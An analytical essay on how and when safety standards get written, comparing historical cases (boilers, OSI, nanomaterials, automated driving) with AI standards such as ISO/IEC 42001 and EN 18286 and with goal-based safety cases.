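An early standard may codify a guess, or fix a design that users soon outgrow. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 led to detailed technical rules for sharing maps and environmental data, written for static datasets. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that these rules worked poorly with live sensors and cloud computing once those became common. The Netherlands had to develop expensive extra software to connect its air-quality monitors to a system designed for batches of data. Spain spent €48 million converting its property records to the required format, which then worked badly with modern cloud platforms.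 A late standard avoids such mistakes, but by then companies have products and customers tied to existing designs, and some people have already been harmed.

Collingridge thought that control was still possible. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, such as keeping options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes and preventing any one design from becoming entrenched. For a standards committee, this means deciding early only what it can decide safely, and making those decisions easy to correct. Committees for boilers, computer networks, nanotechnology and automated driving each made a different choice about what to decide early.

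### The boiler code

High-pressure steam engines spread after James Watt's patent expired in 1800, and their boilers soon began to explode. In the US, 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848, according to an official estimate cited in computer scientist Nancy Leveson's essay comparing steam engines with software (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). A federal law of 1852 reduced steamboat accidents but did not cover boilers in factories. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after engineers founded ASME in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The US had about 100,000 boilers in 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year.

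ASME therefore had a lot of experience to draw on when it formed its boiler code committee in 1911. It also had a recent model in the Massachusetts boiler rules. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, the state set up a five-member board, which published the rules in 1908 (ASME, *140 Years and Counting*). A former member of that board chaired ASME's committee. According to ASME, its president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed the national code.

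The committee submitted its rules in February 1915, as the 1914 edition. The rules were specific. They set allowable working pressures, for example, and required a particular quality of steel for plates exposed to the fire. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the committee's report, which explains that the rules were meant to avoid the hardship of "departing too widely from present practice". Good practice already existed, so the committee could base much of the code on designs that manufacturers knew how to build. The committee also recommended that a permanent committee revise the rules as the technology advanced and hear all interested parties at least once every two years.

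Even so, some manufacturers opposed the limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. Boilers already in use were a particular problem. California's draft orders adopted the code's rules for new boilers unchanged, but altered ten paragraphs on existing ones. Owners could keep an old boiler that didn't meet the orders if an inspector found it safe.

The code was a lasting success. ASME says that it grew from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 large ones in the 2001 edition, and that 49 US states and every Canadian province wrote parts of it into law. But it came late. Britain began enforcing high standards in the late nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The US had only about twice as many people, so population can't explain most of the difference. Much of what American engineers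 needed to know was probably available a generation before they wrote the code.

### OSI and TCP/IP

In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards to let computers from any manufacturer communicate. Engineers knew how to run a network that sent data in small packets, but they had little experience joining many different networks. The committee started with a general model, which ISO published in 1984. It divides communication into seven layers, from the physical signal at the bottom to the user's application at the top. Other groups then wrote protocols for each layer.

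These groups often had to choose between designs that few people had tried, and they settled many disagreements by including both. Telephone companies wanted a network to set up a connection before it carried any data, as it does for a phone call. Many computer scientists preferred to send each packet separately and let the computers at either end deal with any losses. OSI allowed both methods, and had five classes of protocol for the transport layer alone. Two products could therefore follow the standards and still fail to communicate because their makers had chosen different options. Governments and industry groups had to write further documents specifying which options to use.

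The researchers who designed TCP/IP, with funding from the US Defense Department, tested it as they wrote it. In 1977 they used an early version to link a radio network, a satellite network and the wired ARPANET. A year later they split the protocol into IP, which moves packets between networks, and TCP, which makes sure they all arrive. Applications such as live speech could then use IP without TCP, because a lost packet harms them less than a delay. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, before ISO had published its OSI model as a standard. The US government required its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990, but dropped the requirement in 1995, when TCP/IP was far more widely used.

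TCP/IP also had public funding, and universities could get it cheaply as part of a popular version of the Unix operating system. But its designers made mistakes that were hard to undo. In 1981 they fixed the length of an internet address at 32 bits, which gives about 4.3 billion addresses, plenty for a research network but too few for a world of smartphones. The IETF published a replacement with longer addresses in 1995, but many networks still depend on the old ones. Running code shows that a design works at its present size, but it may be a poor guide to how the design will work with a billion users.

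Most OSI protocols fell out of use, but engineers still use the vocabulary of the seven-layer model, the committee's description of the problem those protocols were meant to solve. For example, they refer to routing between networks as "layer 3".

### Nanotechnology

ISO set up its nanotechnology committee, TC 229, in 2005. Companies were already selling products containing extremely small particles, but scientists did not yet know which properties made some of them harmful. The committee began with terminology, measurement and safe working practices. One of its first documents, published in 2008, defined the nanoscale as approximately 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). It did not specify what share of a powder's particles had to be that small for the powder to count as a nanomaterial.

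EU regulators needed a definition of "nanomaterial" because several laws imposed special duties on such materials. In 2011 the European Commission recommended that a material qualify if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. But Faveri and colleagues report that no validated method existed for checking this, and that different techniques classified identical materials differently.

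A hypothetical example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a powder sample contains 100 round particles, of which 50 are 50 nanometres across and 50 are 500 nanometres across. Exactly half are small enough, so the powder is a nanomaterial, even though the small particles make up only about 0.1% of its mass. If an instrument misses ten of the small particles, it counts 40 out of 90, or 44%, and the powder no longer qualifies. Instruments that measure scattered light can easily miss small particles when large ones are present.

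The EU then funded NanoDefine, a project with 29 partners in 11 countries, to make the definition usable. The partners evaluated more than 40 measurement techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and built software that helps users choose a method. When the Commission revised its definition in 2022, it referred to their work. Faveri and colleagues conclude that definitions and measurement standards should come early, because fixing incompatible systems later takes "exponentially more effort". Their four case studies can't show that the effort grows exponentially, but the nanotechnology case supports the order they recommend. The early threshold may also have helped by giving laboratories a definite quantity to learn to measure.

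Even the core vocabulary of nanotechnology became a full ISO standard only in 2023, 18 years after ISO set up the committee.

### Automated driving

Since 2011, carmakers have used the standard ISO 26262 to manage the danger of faulty electronics. Driver-assistance systems added a danger that it did not cover. A camera can work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such limitations and from foreseeable misuse. In 2019, ISO published a provisional specification on SOTIF, ISO/PAS 21448, which dealt mainly with systems that assist a human driver.

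The specification sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer looks for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests, and then improves the system or restricts where drivers can use it. The specification sets no maximum crash rate. The developer has to define an acceptable level of remaining risk and gather evidence that the system meets it.

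A numerical limit would have been easy to write but very hard to check. In the US, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. If automated cars had the same death rate, their chance of covering *m* million miles without a death would be e^(−*m*/80), which falls to 5% at about 240 million miles. A developer's cars would therefore have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than average. A major software change could make much of that evidence out of date.

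ISO published the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It is much longer and extends to driverless vehicles, but it still leaves developers to justify what level of risk is acceptable. Engineers had three years to try out the concepts and procedures in the provisional version, but this did not produce an agreed limit on risk. It's hard to say how much safer the standard has made cars, because manufacturers adopted it while also improving their sensors and software. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, takes a goal-based approach to the same problem.

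### What committees settle first

In all four cases, people agreed on how to describe or test the technology before they agreed on how safe or how uniform it had to be:

| Technology | Settled early | Settled later or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Test methods (1884) | Materials and pressure limits (1914) |
| OSI networks | The seven-layer model | Which protocol options to use |
| Nanotechnology | Provisional terms, measurement and working practices | A workable legal threshold |
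| Automated driving | Types of hazard and the developer's duties | An acceptable crash rate |

Terms are usually easiest to agree on, because nobody has to redesign a product to use a new word. Agreement gets harder when a law attaches duties to the definition. The EU's 50% threshold decided which materials faced extra regulation, so for manufacturers it worked much like a numerical limit.

Companies can accept a common measurement method while they still disagree about what result is good enough. For example, ASME's boiler test code came 30 years before its construction code. A limit may have no clear meaning without a common method, as the EU found with nanomaterials.

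Reporting formats are also relatively easy to agree on, and the reports provide evidence for later requirements. Boiler makers, users, insurers and unions drafted California's orders together. Under the draft, inspectors had to file their reports on standard forms within 21 days, and insurers had to report every boiler they refused to cover and explain why. A committee can learn from such records which designs fail, even if its members can't yet agree on a better one.

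Management duties, such as assigning responsibility and keeping records, apply to almost any design, which helps explain why JTC 21 finished its quality management standard first. But a company can carry out all of these duties and still sell a dangerous product.

Setting numerical limits or requiring particular designs takes much more knowledge, because the committee has to know how a design affects the harm. Such requirements also favour some companies' products over others, which gives the disadvantaged companies a reason to withhold agreement. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) warned in *Repurposing the Wheel* that an AI standard tied to one system architecture might not be useful for long. They also thought that the lack of an agreed definition of AI made it hard to develop widely accepted measures. A committee can postpone limits and design requirements, and some people propose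 leaving the newest issues to other organisations altogether.

### Documents that committees expect to replace

Besides technical specifications and publicly available specifications, ISO committees can publish technical reports. The IETF publishes its standards and other documents in a series called "requests for comments" (RFCs), which includes experimental RFCs.

| Document | Purpose | Example |
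|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Gives information, with no requirements | Safe working practices for nanotechnology (2008) |
| Technical specification | Sets requirements on a subject that is still developing | Terms for nanoparticles (2008) |
| Publicly available specification | Meets an urgent need for requirements | ISO/PAS 21448 on driver assistance (2019) |
| Experimental RFC | Describes a protocol for engineers to try out | Two methods of checking email senders (2006) |

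A technical report suits a committee that has collected useful experience but can't yet turn it into rules. It contains no requirements, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording. Technical specifications and publicly available specifications let users try out requirements, and the six-year limit on the latter forces the committee to revisit the text.

The email case shows how an experiment can settle an argument. Engineers wanted to detect messages with forged sender addresses, but could not agree on which of two similar methods to use, SPF or Sender ID. In 2006 the IETF published both as experimental and asked people to observe how they performed over the next two years. A review in 2012 found that SPF was widely used and Sender ID was not, and in 2014 SPF became a Proposed Standard. The process took much longer than planned, but the committee could base its choice on what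 people had used.

This worked because both methods could run side by side and the results were easy to observe. A trial of a safety requirement may expose people to the harm it is supposed to prevent, and the requirement's popularity would be poor evidence that it works. Provisional documents also become harder to change as more people rely on them. A buyer may write one into a contract as if it were finished, and a supplier who redesigns a product to comply then has a reason to oppose changes.

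### Were boilers an easy case?

Boilers may have been unusually easy to standardise. Their explosions were frequent and obvious, and engineers could study steam and steel in a laboratory. If the code depended on these conditions, it is a poor model for technologies whose failures are rare, hidden or badly understood.

The frequency of explosions helped insurers learn which boiler designs were more dangerous. At a rate of one in 500 per year, an insurer with 10,000 boilers could expect about 20 explosions a year, enough to notice within a few years that one common design failed much more often than another. At a rate of one in a million, the same insurer would see about one explosion per century and learn almost nothing from it.

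The visibility of explosions helped less, because their causes were often hidden. In 1830 the US Treasury sent two investigators to find out why steamboats were exploding, but the owners and officers refused to help them, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Somebody had to collect the evidence deliberately. In Britain, for example, the chief engineer of a boiler inspection and insurance company compiled a book of cases (Marten, *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, 1872).

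For much of the century, engineers did not understand explosions well either. Some believed water added to an overheated boiler turned instantly into explosive steam. Others thought only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested these theories with federal money, using small boilers made of glass and iron. It found that adding water reduced the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. Even so, Leveson writes that engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850.

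This ignorance undermined some safety rules more than others. French law required steamboat boilers to have a metal alloy plug that would melt and release steam if the boiler got too hot. The law relied on a guess about how the plug would behave, and the Franklin Institute discovered that pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, making the plug less reliable. By contrast, an 1817 Philadelphia panel could not determine why boilers exploded, but it recommended pressure tests and two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. These precautions made sense under most of the competing theories. The 1852 steamboat law also reduced accidents before the science was complete.

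The objection is therefore stronger against the detailed requirements of the 1914 code, which needed decades of accidents and research, than against inspection, testing and protection from tampering, which engineers could justify much earlier. Boilers were also still changing when the committee began its work. Typical steam pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, although that is slow compared with modern computing.

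A more serious difference, Leveson points out, is that computers can control systems in which even a few accidents may be disastrous, so engineers can't wait for failures to accumulate and learn from those. They have to cause failures deliberately under safe conditions, as the Franklin Institute did when it burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. Such tests can replace experience only if a system fails in the test as it would in use. That assumption was fairly safe for an iron boiler but is much less safe for software that people keep using in new ways.

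## Four ways to write a requirement

A committee that knows why boilers burst can tell manufacturers how to build them. It can still write requirements without that knowledge, but someone else then has to supply it, and the wording of each requirement determines who does.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts government rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or producing results, which include accidents and pollution as well as goods. In a standard, process requirements direct the planning, prescriptive requirements fix the actions, and performance requirements limit the results. A fourth type, the goal-based requirement, falls outside this scheme. It states a safety goal and leaves the developer to argue, with evidence, that the product meets it.

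### A pressure vessel in four versions

Suppose a committee wants to stop compressed-air tanks from bursting. The tank is a steel cylinder one metre across, with a maximum working pressure of 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The committee could write any of these requirements (the wording and numbers are invented):

| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Make the wall from grade X steel at least 6 mm thick, and fit a relief valve that opens at 10 bar. |
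| Performance | The tank must hold water at 15 bar for 30 minutes without leaking or permanently changing shape. |
| Process | The manufacturer must identify the ways the tank could burst, decide how to control each one, put a named person in charge and keep records. |
| Goal-based | The manufacturer must show, with evidence, that the tank is acceptably unlikely to burst in its stated use and lifetime. |

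To write the prescriptive version, the committee has to do the engineering. Pressure *p* in a thin cylinder of diameter *D* and wall thickness *t* puts a stress of *pD*/(2*t*) on the wall. If the committee allows a stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre, a tank 1 metre in diameter at 10 bar (1 newton per square millimetre) needs a wall 5 mm thick, and the committee might add a millimetre for rust. The manufacturer can follow the rule without understanding it. An inspector needs only a thickness gauge, the steel's certificate and a look at the valve. But the rule becomes outdated quickly, because a 4 mm tank of some stronger steel may be just as safe and still not comply. A manufacturer can also follow the rule exactly and skimp on something it leaves out, such as the welds.

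The performance version lets the manufacturer use any material. The committee has to know which test predicts safe use, and the manufacturer has to know how to build a tank that passes it. The inspector fills the tank with water, raises the pressure and looks for leaks. Water releases far less energy than compressed air if the wall fails. New materials don't make this rule obsolete, though they may fail in ways the test doesn't reveal. A dishonest manufacturer can submit a specially strengthened sample. A rival can also try to have the rule interpreted as prescriptive, as M&M did with the boiler code's rule on fuel cut-offs.

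To write the process version, the committee needs to know what good planning looks like but not much about tanks. The manufacturer has to know how tanks burst. An inspector reads the records and checks whether the staff follow them. The wording would suit a carbon-fibre tank equally well, so it hardly goes out of date. The process version is also the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a manufacturer can list the hazards it has already dealt with and leave out the one that would be expensive to fix.

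The goal-based version requires the manufacturer to show that the tank is safe, not just to carry out the right activities. The manufacturer might combine stress calculations, burst tests and records of past failures into an argument for the tank's safety. To judge that argument, the inspector needs to know nearly as much as the manufacturer, especially to notice a cause of failure it omits. The goal remains applicable over time, but the argument can become outdated, for example if a customer starts filling the tank fifty times a day instead of once. A manufacturer can game the requirement by selecting favourable evidence, or by describing the intended use so narrowly that it excludes difficult conditions.

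Many real standards mix these types. American food regulators, for instance, required meat plants to plan against contamination and also set limits on bacteria.

### When to regulate the planning

In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the best type of rule depends on how similar the companies are and how easily a regulator can measure the results. If companies use similar technology that changes slowly, the regulator can prescribe it. If the results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a performance limit and leave the method to the companies. If neither is true, the case for regulating how companies plan is strong, because each company knows its own operations better than any regulator does. Chemical safety fits this description. The main US rule protecting workers covered more than 25,000 sites with very different equipment, and serious accidents were too rare to be used to measure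 each site's safety.

AI systems fit it too, because they differ widely, they change quickly and many of their harms are hard to measure. On this theory, AI standards should consist largely of process requirements, and most of them do. But the theory only identifies where such requirements could work better than the alternatives, and process requirements still depend on somebody checking the plans.

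Food safety shows how difficult that can be. Under a system called HACCP, a food company identifies the steps, such as cooking, at which it can control a hazard. It sets its own limit for each step, monitors the step and records the results. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year and usually looked at one product line. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

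Companies may also have a reason not to look for problems. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that thinks a study of its operations has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will do the study if it costs less than that. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of finding a $2 million safety measure that the regulator would force the company to adopt. The expected result is now a loss of $100,000, before the cost of the study itself, so the company would prefer not to do it.

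The regulator can respond by making the study compulsory. A reluctant company may still study the wrong things, though, and the hazards that only its own experts could find are often the easiest for it to hide.

Massachusetts avoided part of this problem. It required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, probably because those projects also saved money. Where safety costs more than it saves, requiring a plan may achieve little unless someone also enforces it. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such methods can produce good results, but not results significant or reliable enough to make them the mainstay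 of environmental protection.

### Choosing a valid test

Performance requirements seem to avoid these problems, because a company can't pass a pressure test with paperwork. But the test has to measure the danger the committee cares about. The water test shows that a tank can withstand high pressure once. A tank that a workshop fills and empties every day may pass it and still crack years later from metal fatigue. The committee could add a test of 10,000 pressure cycles, but it would first have to know that fatigue matters.

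Meat inspection had similar difficulties. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but a plant may have to ship fresh meat before the results arrive, and the concentration of bacteria can vary within a batch. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture had exceeded its authority with its Salmonella limits, because they were partly a measure of contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A processor with a clean plant could fail the test because of its supplier.

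A product can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The limit was clear, and the test measurements were accurate but didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road.

### How long a trial has to last

Even a valid test may take too long if the failure is rare. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts off a boiler's burner when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, and the developer chooses one based on how much the system must reduce risk. Each level has a target range for the rate of dangerous failures. For a system in continuous use, the upper limit is one failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 and one in 100 million hours at level 4.

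The earlier estimate that automated cars would need about 240 million miles without a death comes from a general formula for how long a system must run without failing to show that it meets a target. Let *p* be the highest acceptable chance of failure in one hour (or one mile), and assume that each hour is independent of the others. A system with exactly that failure rate gets through *n* hours without failing with probability

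(1 − *p*)^*n*

For the trial to be convincing, this probability must be small. With a confidence level of *C*, it must be no more than 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. The trial must therefore last about three times as long as the average time between failures at the acceptable rate. For the IEC 61508 levels, this gives:

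| Safety integrity level | Failures must be rarer than | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | One in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| 3 | One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 4 | One in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

A manufacturer can shorten the trial by running many copies at once. With 1,000 identical controllers, the trial for level 3 would take 3.4 years. For hardware, engineers can also calculate a failure rate from data on the components. Software's failure rate is harder to predict, because software doesn't wear out. It fails when it meets conditions that its programmers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen. IEC 61508 therefore recommends methods of designing, programming and testing software, which become stricter at each level, instead of relying on a measured failure rate. So although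 the standard's targets look like performance requirements, it controls software largely through the way people develop it.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula to driverless cars, using the lower American death rate of 2013. This was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *p* was 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover

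*n* = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is the most favourable case. If one person died during the trial, the total distance would rise to about 435 million miles. A trial that allows no deaths would also reject many good cars. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, rather than just showing that it was below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

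Measuring more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet was no worse. A committee could therefore set a limit on injuries instead of deaths, but it would be assuming that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. That may not be true of a system that handles ordinary traffic well but occasionally makes a terrible mistake.

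An average can also hide who bears the risk. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Phil Koopman (2025) argued that the overall failure rate is not all that matters. Self-driving cars that kill fewer people in total might still kill more pedestrians, or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, consists mainly of process requirements. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, give people responsibility for carrying it out and make sure they are competent. It must assess the risks of its AI work, decide how to treat them, and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and incident reporting. The organisation compares its controls with the list and justifies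 any it leaves out. It then audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects what went wrong.

An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things within a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single department. The certificate does not show that any particular model is accurate, secure or safe. The standard sets no minimum score for models, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one releases a model that the other would reject. The certificate may still be useful to a buyer, because a company that keeps records and assigns responsibility is probably more likely to notice and fix faults. But the buyer has to ask separately for evidence about the model.

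The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act partly because the two define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

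Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. If the system wrongly rejects many reliable applicants from one ethnic group, this may cost the bank very little, but it does serious harm to the applicants. The bank's impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 should find this harm, but the standard gives the bank more freedom than the Act would to decide how much the harm matters.

### What EN 18286 requires instead

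EN 18286 also sets out a management system, but bases it on the law. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. It uses the Act's concept of risk, and has separate clauses for the risk that the management system won't work properly and the risk that an AI system will harm people.

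The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, must identify every legal requirement that applies and write a strategy for meeting each one. It can use a harmonised standard, another standard or its own technical solution. If it uses its own solution, it must justify that choice and document objective evidence that the system complies. The provider must also control its suppliers, review changes to the system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists the same main subjects for the published version, and notes that a company already following ISO/IEC 42001 can build on its existing management system.

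The draft's clause on testing requires the provider to write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The tests must be reproducible, and the plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for deciding whether the system passes. But the provider chooses the limits. The draft mentions AI systems that detect when someone has fallen. One maker might require its system to detect 98% of falls and another only 85%, and both could satisfy the clause. The maker with the lower limit would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the Act, but that question belongs mainly to the unfinished standard on risk management.

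EN 18286 therefore uses a process requirement to make companies write their own performance requirements. This is better than asking only for a general testing procedure, because an auditor can compare the results with a written limit. It would be better still if companies had to set the limit before they saw the results. Otherwise a company whose detector catches 85% of falls can decide that 85% is enough.

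In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a single verb can also change what a company has to do. The draft says a provider "should consider" consulting affected people about fundamental rights. An example beneath one such clause calls it "essential" to consult workers about a system that recruits or manages them. But examples don't create requirements, so a company could apparently consult nobody and still conform to the draft.

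### The Commission's checklist

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. About a dozen officials, including some from the Joint Research Centre, took part. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and the way they fitted together. The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in general, and the Commission planned to use it again for the final reviews. Under this checklist, a standard should:

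- agree with EU law, without interpreting the legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably;
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way;
- set requirements for the design and properties of a product, not for a company or its competence and resources.

EN 18286 fits the last criterion badly. Most of its requirements begin with "the provider shall", and the draft has separate clauses on the provider's resources and the competence of its staff. The Commission still cited the standard, and presumably read the criterion flexibly because Article 17 itself requires providers to have a quality management system, including arrangements for managing resources. No committee could turn that into a requirement on a product. The checklist suits goods such as air tanks, where the law mostly regulates the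 finished product.

The criterion makes more sense for the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, since these are properties of an AI system. But even here the JRC brief accepts that a general standard may not be able to fix the result for every system. It suggests a division of labour, roughly as follows:

| Subject | What the standard can fix | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
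| Logging | Minimum contents, such as times, versions and user actions | Which other events to log |
| Accuracy | How to choose, measure and report it | The measure and the minimum score, for most systems |
| Human oversight | How to select and test the arrangements | The arrangements themselves |
| Cybersecurity | Security objectives and how to verify them | The particular defences |

Only the minimum contents of a log and some of the security objectives are clearly requirements on the product. Most of the rest are requirements on how the provider makes and justifies a decision. But the JRC brief calls for standards to specify outcomes as well as processes, and to state the criteria a provider must apply when choosing a measure or limit.

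A process requirement can satisfy the criterion on objective verification, at least in a narrow sense. Two auditors can easily agree on whether a company wrote a test plan, included a numerical limit and met it, though they may disagree about whether the limit protects anyone. A committee that wants verifiable requirements may therefore write more about documents and less about the harm the documents are supposed to prevent.

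The ban on interpreting the law makes this harder to avoid. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no number. A committee that supplies one may be interpreting the law, but if it doesn't, each provider has to choose, and the standard may allow the arbitrary choices that the checklist is meant to prevent. The committee can limit those choices by saying what evidence a provider needs, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

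Narrower standards could settle more of these questions. The JRC brief mentions work on accuracy standards for particular types of AI, such as systems that analyse images or language. A committee that dealt only with fall detectors could agree on a set of recorded falls, a test procedure and a minimum detection rate. The companies would be more alike and the results easier to measure, the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer expect prescriptive and performance rules to work. But Europe would then need many more standards, and JTC 21 already has too few experts to finish the general ones on time.

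## How goal-based standards have worked and failed

A goal-based standard spares the committee much of this work, because nobody has to agree on one detection rate for every fall detector. Each developer has to show that its product is safe enough, usually in a document called a safety case. British military rules define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries, from healthcare to high-rise building, have since adopted them. Some AI developers now write them too. The approach still needs experts, mostly after the committee has finished, to judge each developer's argument.

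### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the maker of the compressed-air tank has to show that it is acceptably unlikely to burst. A very short safety case might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | In the tank's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tank is acceptably unlikely to burst during 20 years of use at up to 10 bar. |
| Argument | A tank can burst if its wall is too weak, if repeated filling cracks it, if rust thins it or if the pressure rises too high. The maker has controlled each cause. |
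| Evidence | Stress calculations, tests in which three tanks survived 30,000 fillings, rust measurements from old tanks, and tests of the relief valve. |
| Assumptions | The owner fills the tank once a day and drains the water that collects inside. |
| Independent review | An engineer who doesn't answer to the maker's managers checks the evidence and looks for causes the argument leaves out. |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Surviving 30,000 fillings means little on its own, so the maker points out that one filling a day adds up to about 7,300 in 20 years, about a quarter of what the test tanks survived. This reasoning assumes one filling a day. A customer who fills the tank 50 times a day will reach 30,000 fillings in about 20 months, so the maker needs new evidence to cover such heavy use or has to prohibit it.

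The reviewer might notice that the argument doesn't mention bad welds, or ask whether the three test tanks came off the ordinary production line. These questions are more useful before the maker has built a factory. Feakins and colleagues stress that work on a safety case should start with the design and continue until the product is retired.

### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the oil platform Piper Alpha started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, traced the disaster to poor communication and weak management. Crews used written permits to keep track of equipment that was out of service for maintenance, and this system had probably failed on the night of the explosion. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that it had also failed in an earlier accident, for which the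 operator, Occidental, was prosecuted and fined (Hansard, 1990).

Occidental had already faced punishment under the old system, and government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil and Gas Journal, 1991) describes that system as a set of rigid rules for all installations, enforced by inspection. Cullen thought the system didn't focus enough on how Occidental managed safety. An inspector with a list of required equipment can check that a pump has a safety valve, but the list won't show whether the night shift knows that the day shift has removed it.

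There may also have been too few inspectors. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said the government had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two were probably counting different jobs.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that operators should submit a safety case for every installation, covering safety management, major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of escape. Under his recommendations, most of the new regulations would set goals, though he expected to keep some detailed rules. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. The new regulations took effect in 1993, and from 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British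 waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the early results. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent companies 588 notes about problems that could prevent acceptance. In a small sample of safety cases, about 10% of the assessors' notes led to tangible improvements, while the rest produced clarifications or extra information. Some improvements were large. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines. After HSE questioned whether the risks on one drilling rig were tolerable, the owner withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. Companies probably also fixed some problems before submitting their safety cases, because they knew HSE would look for them.

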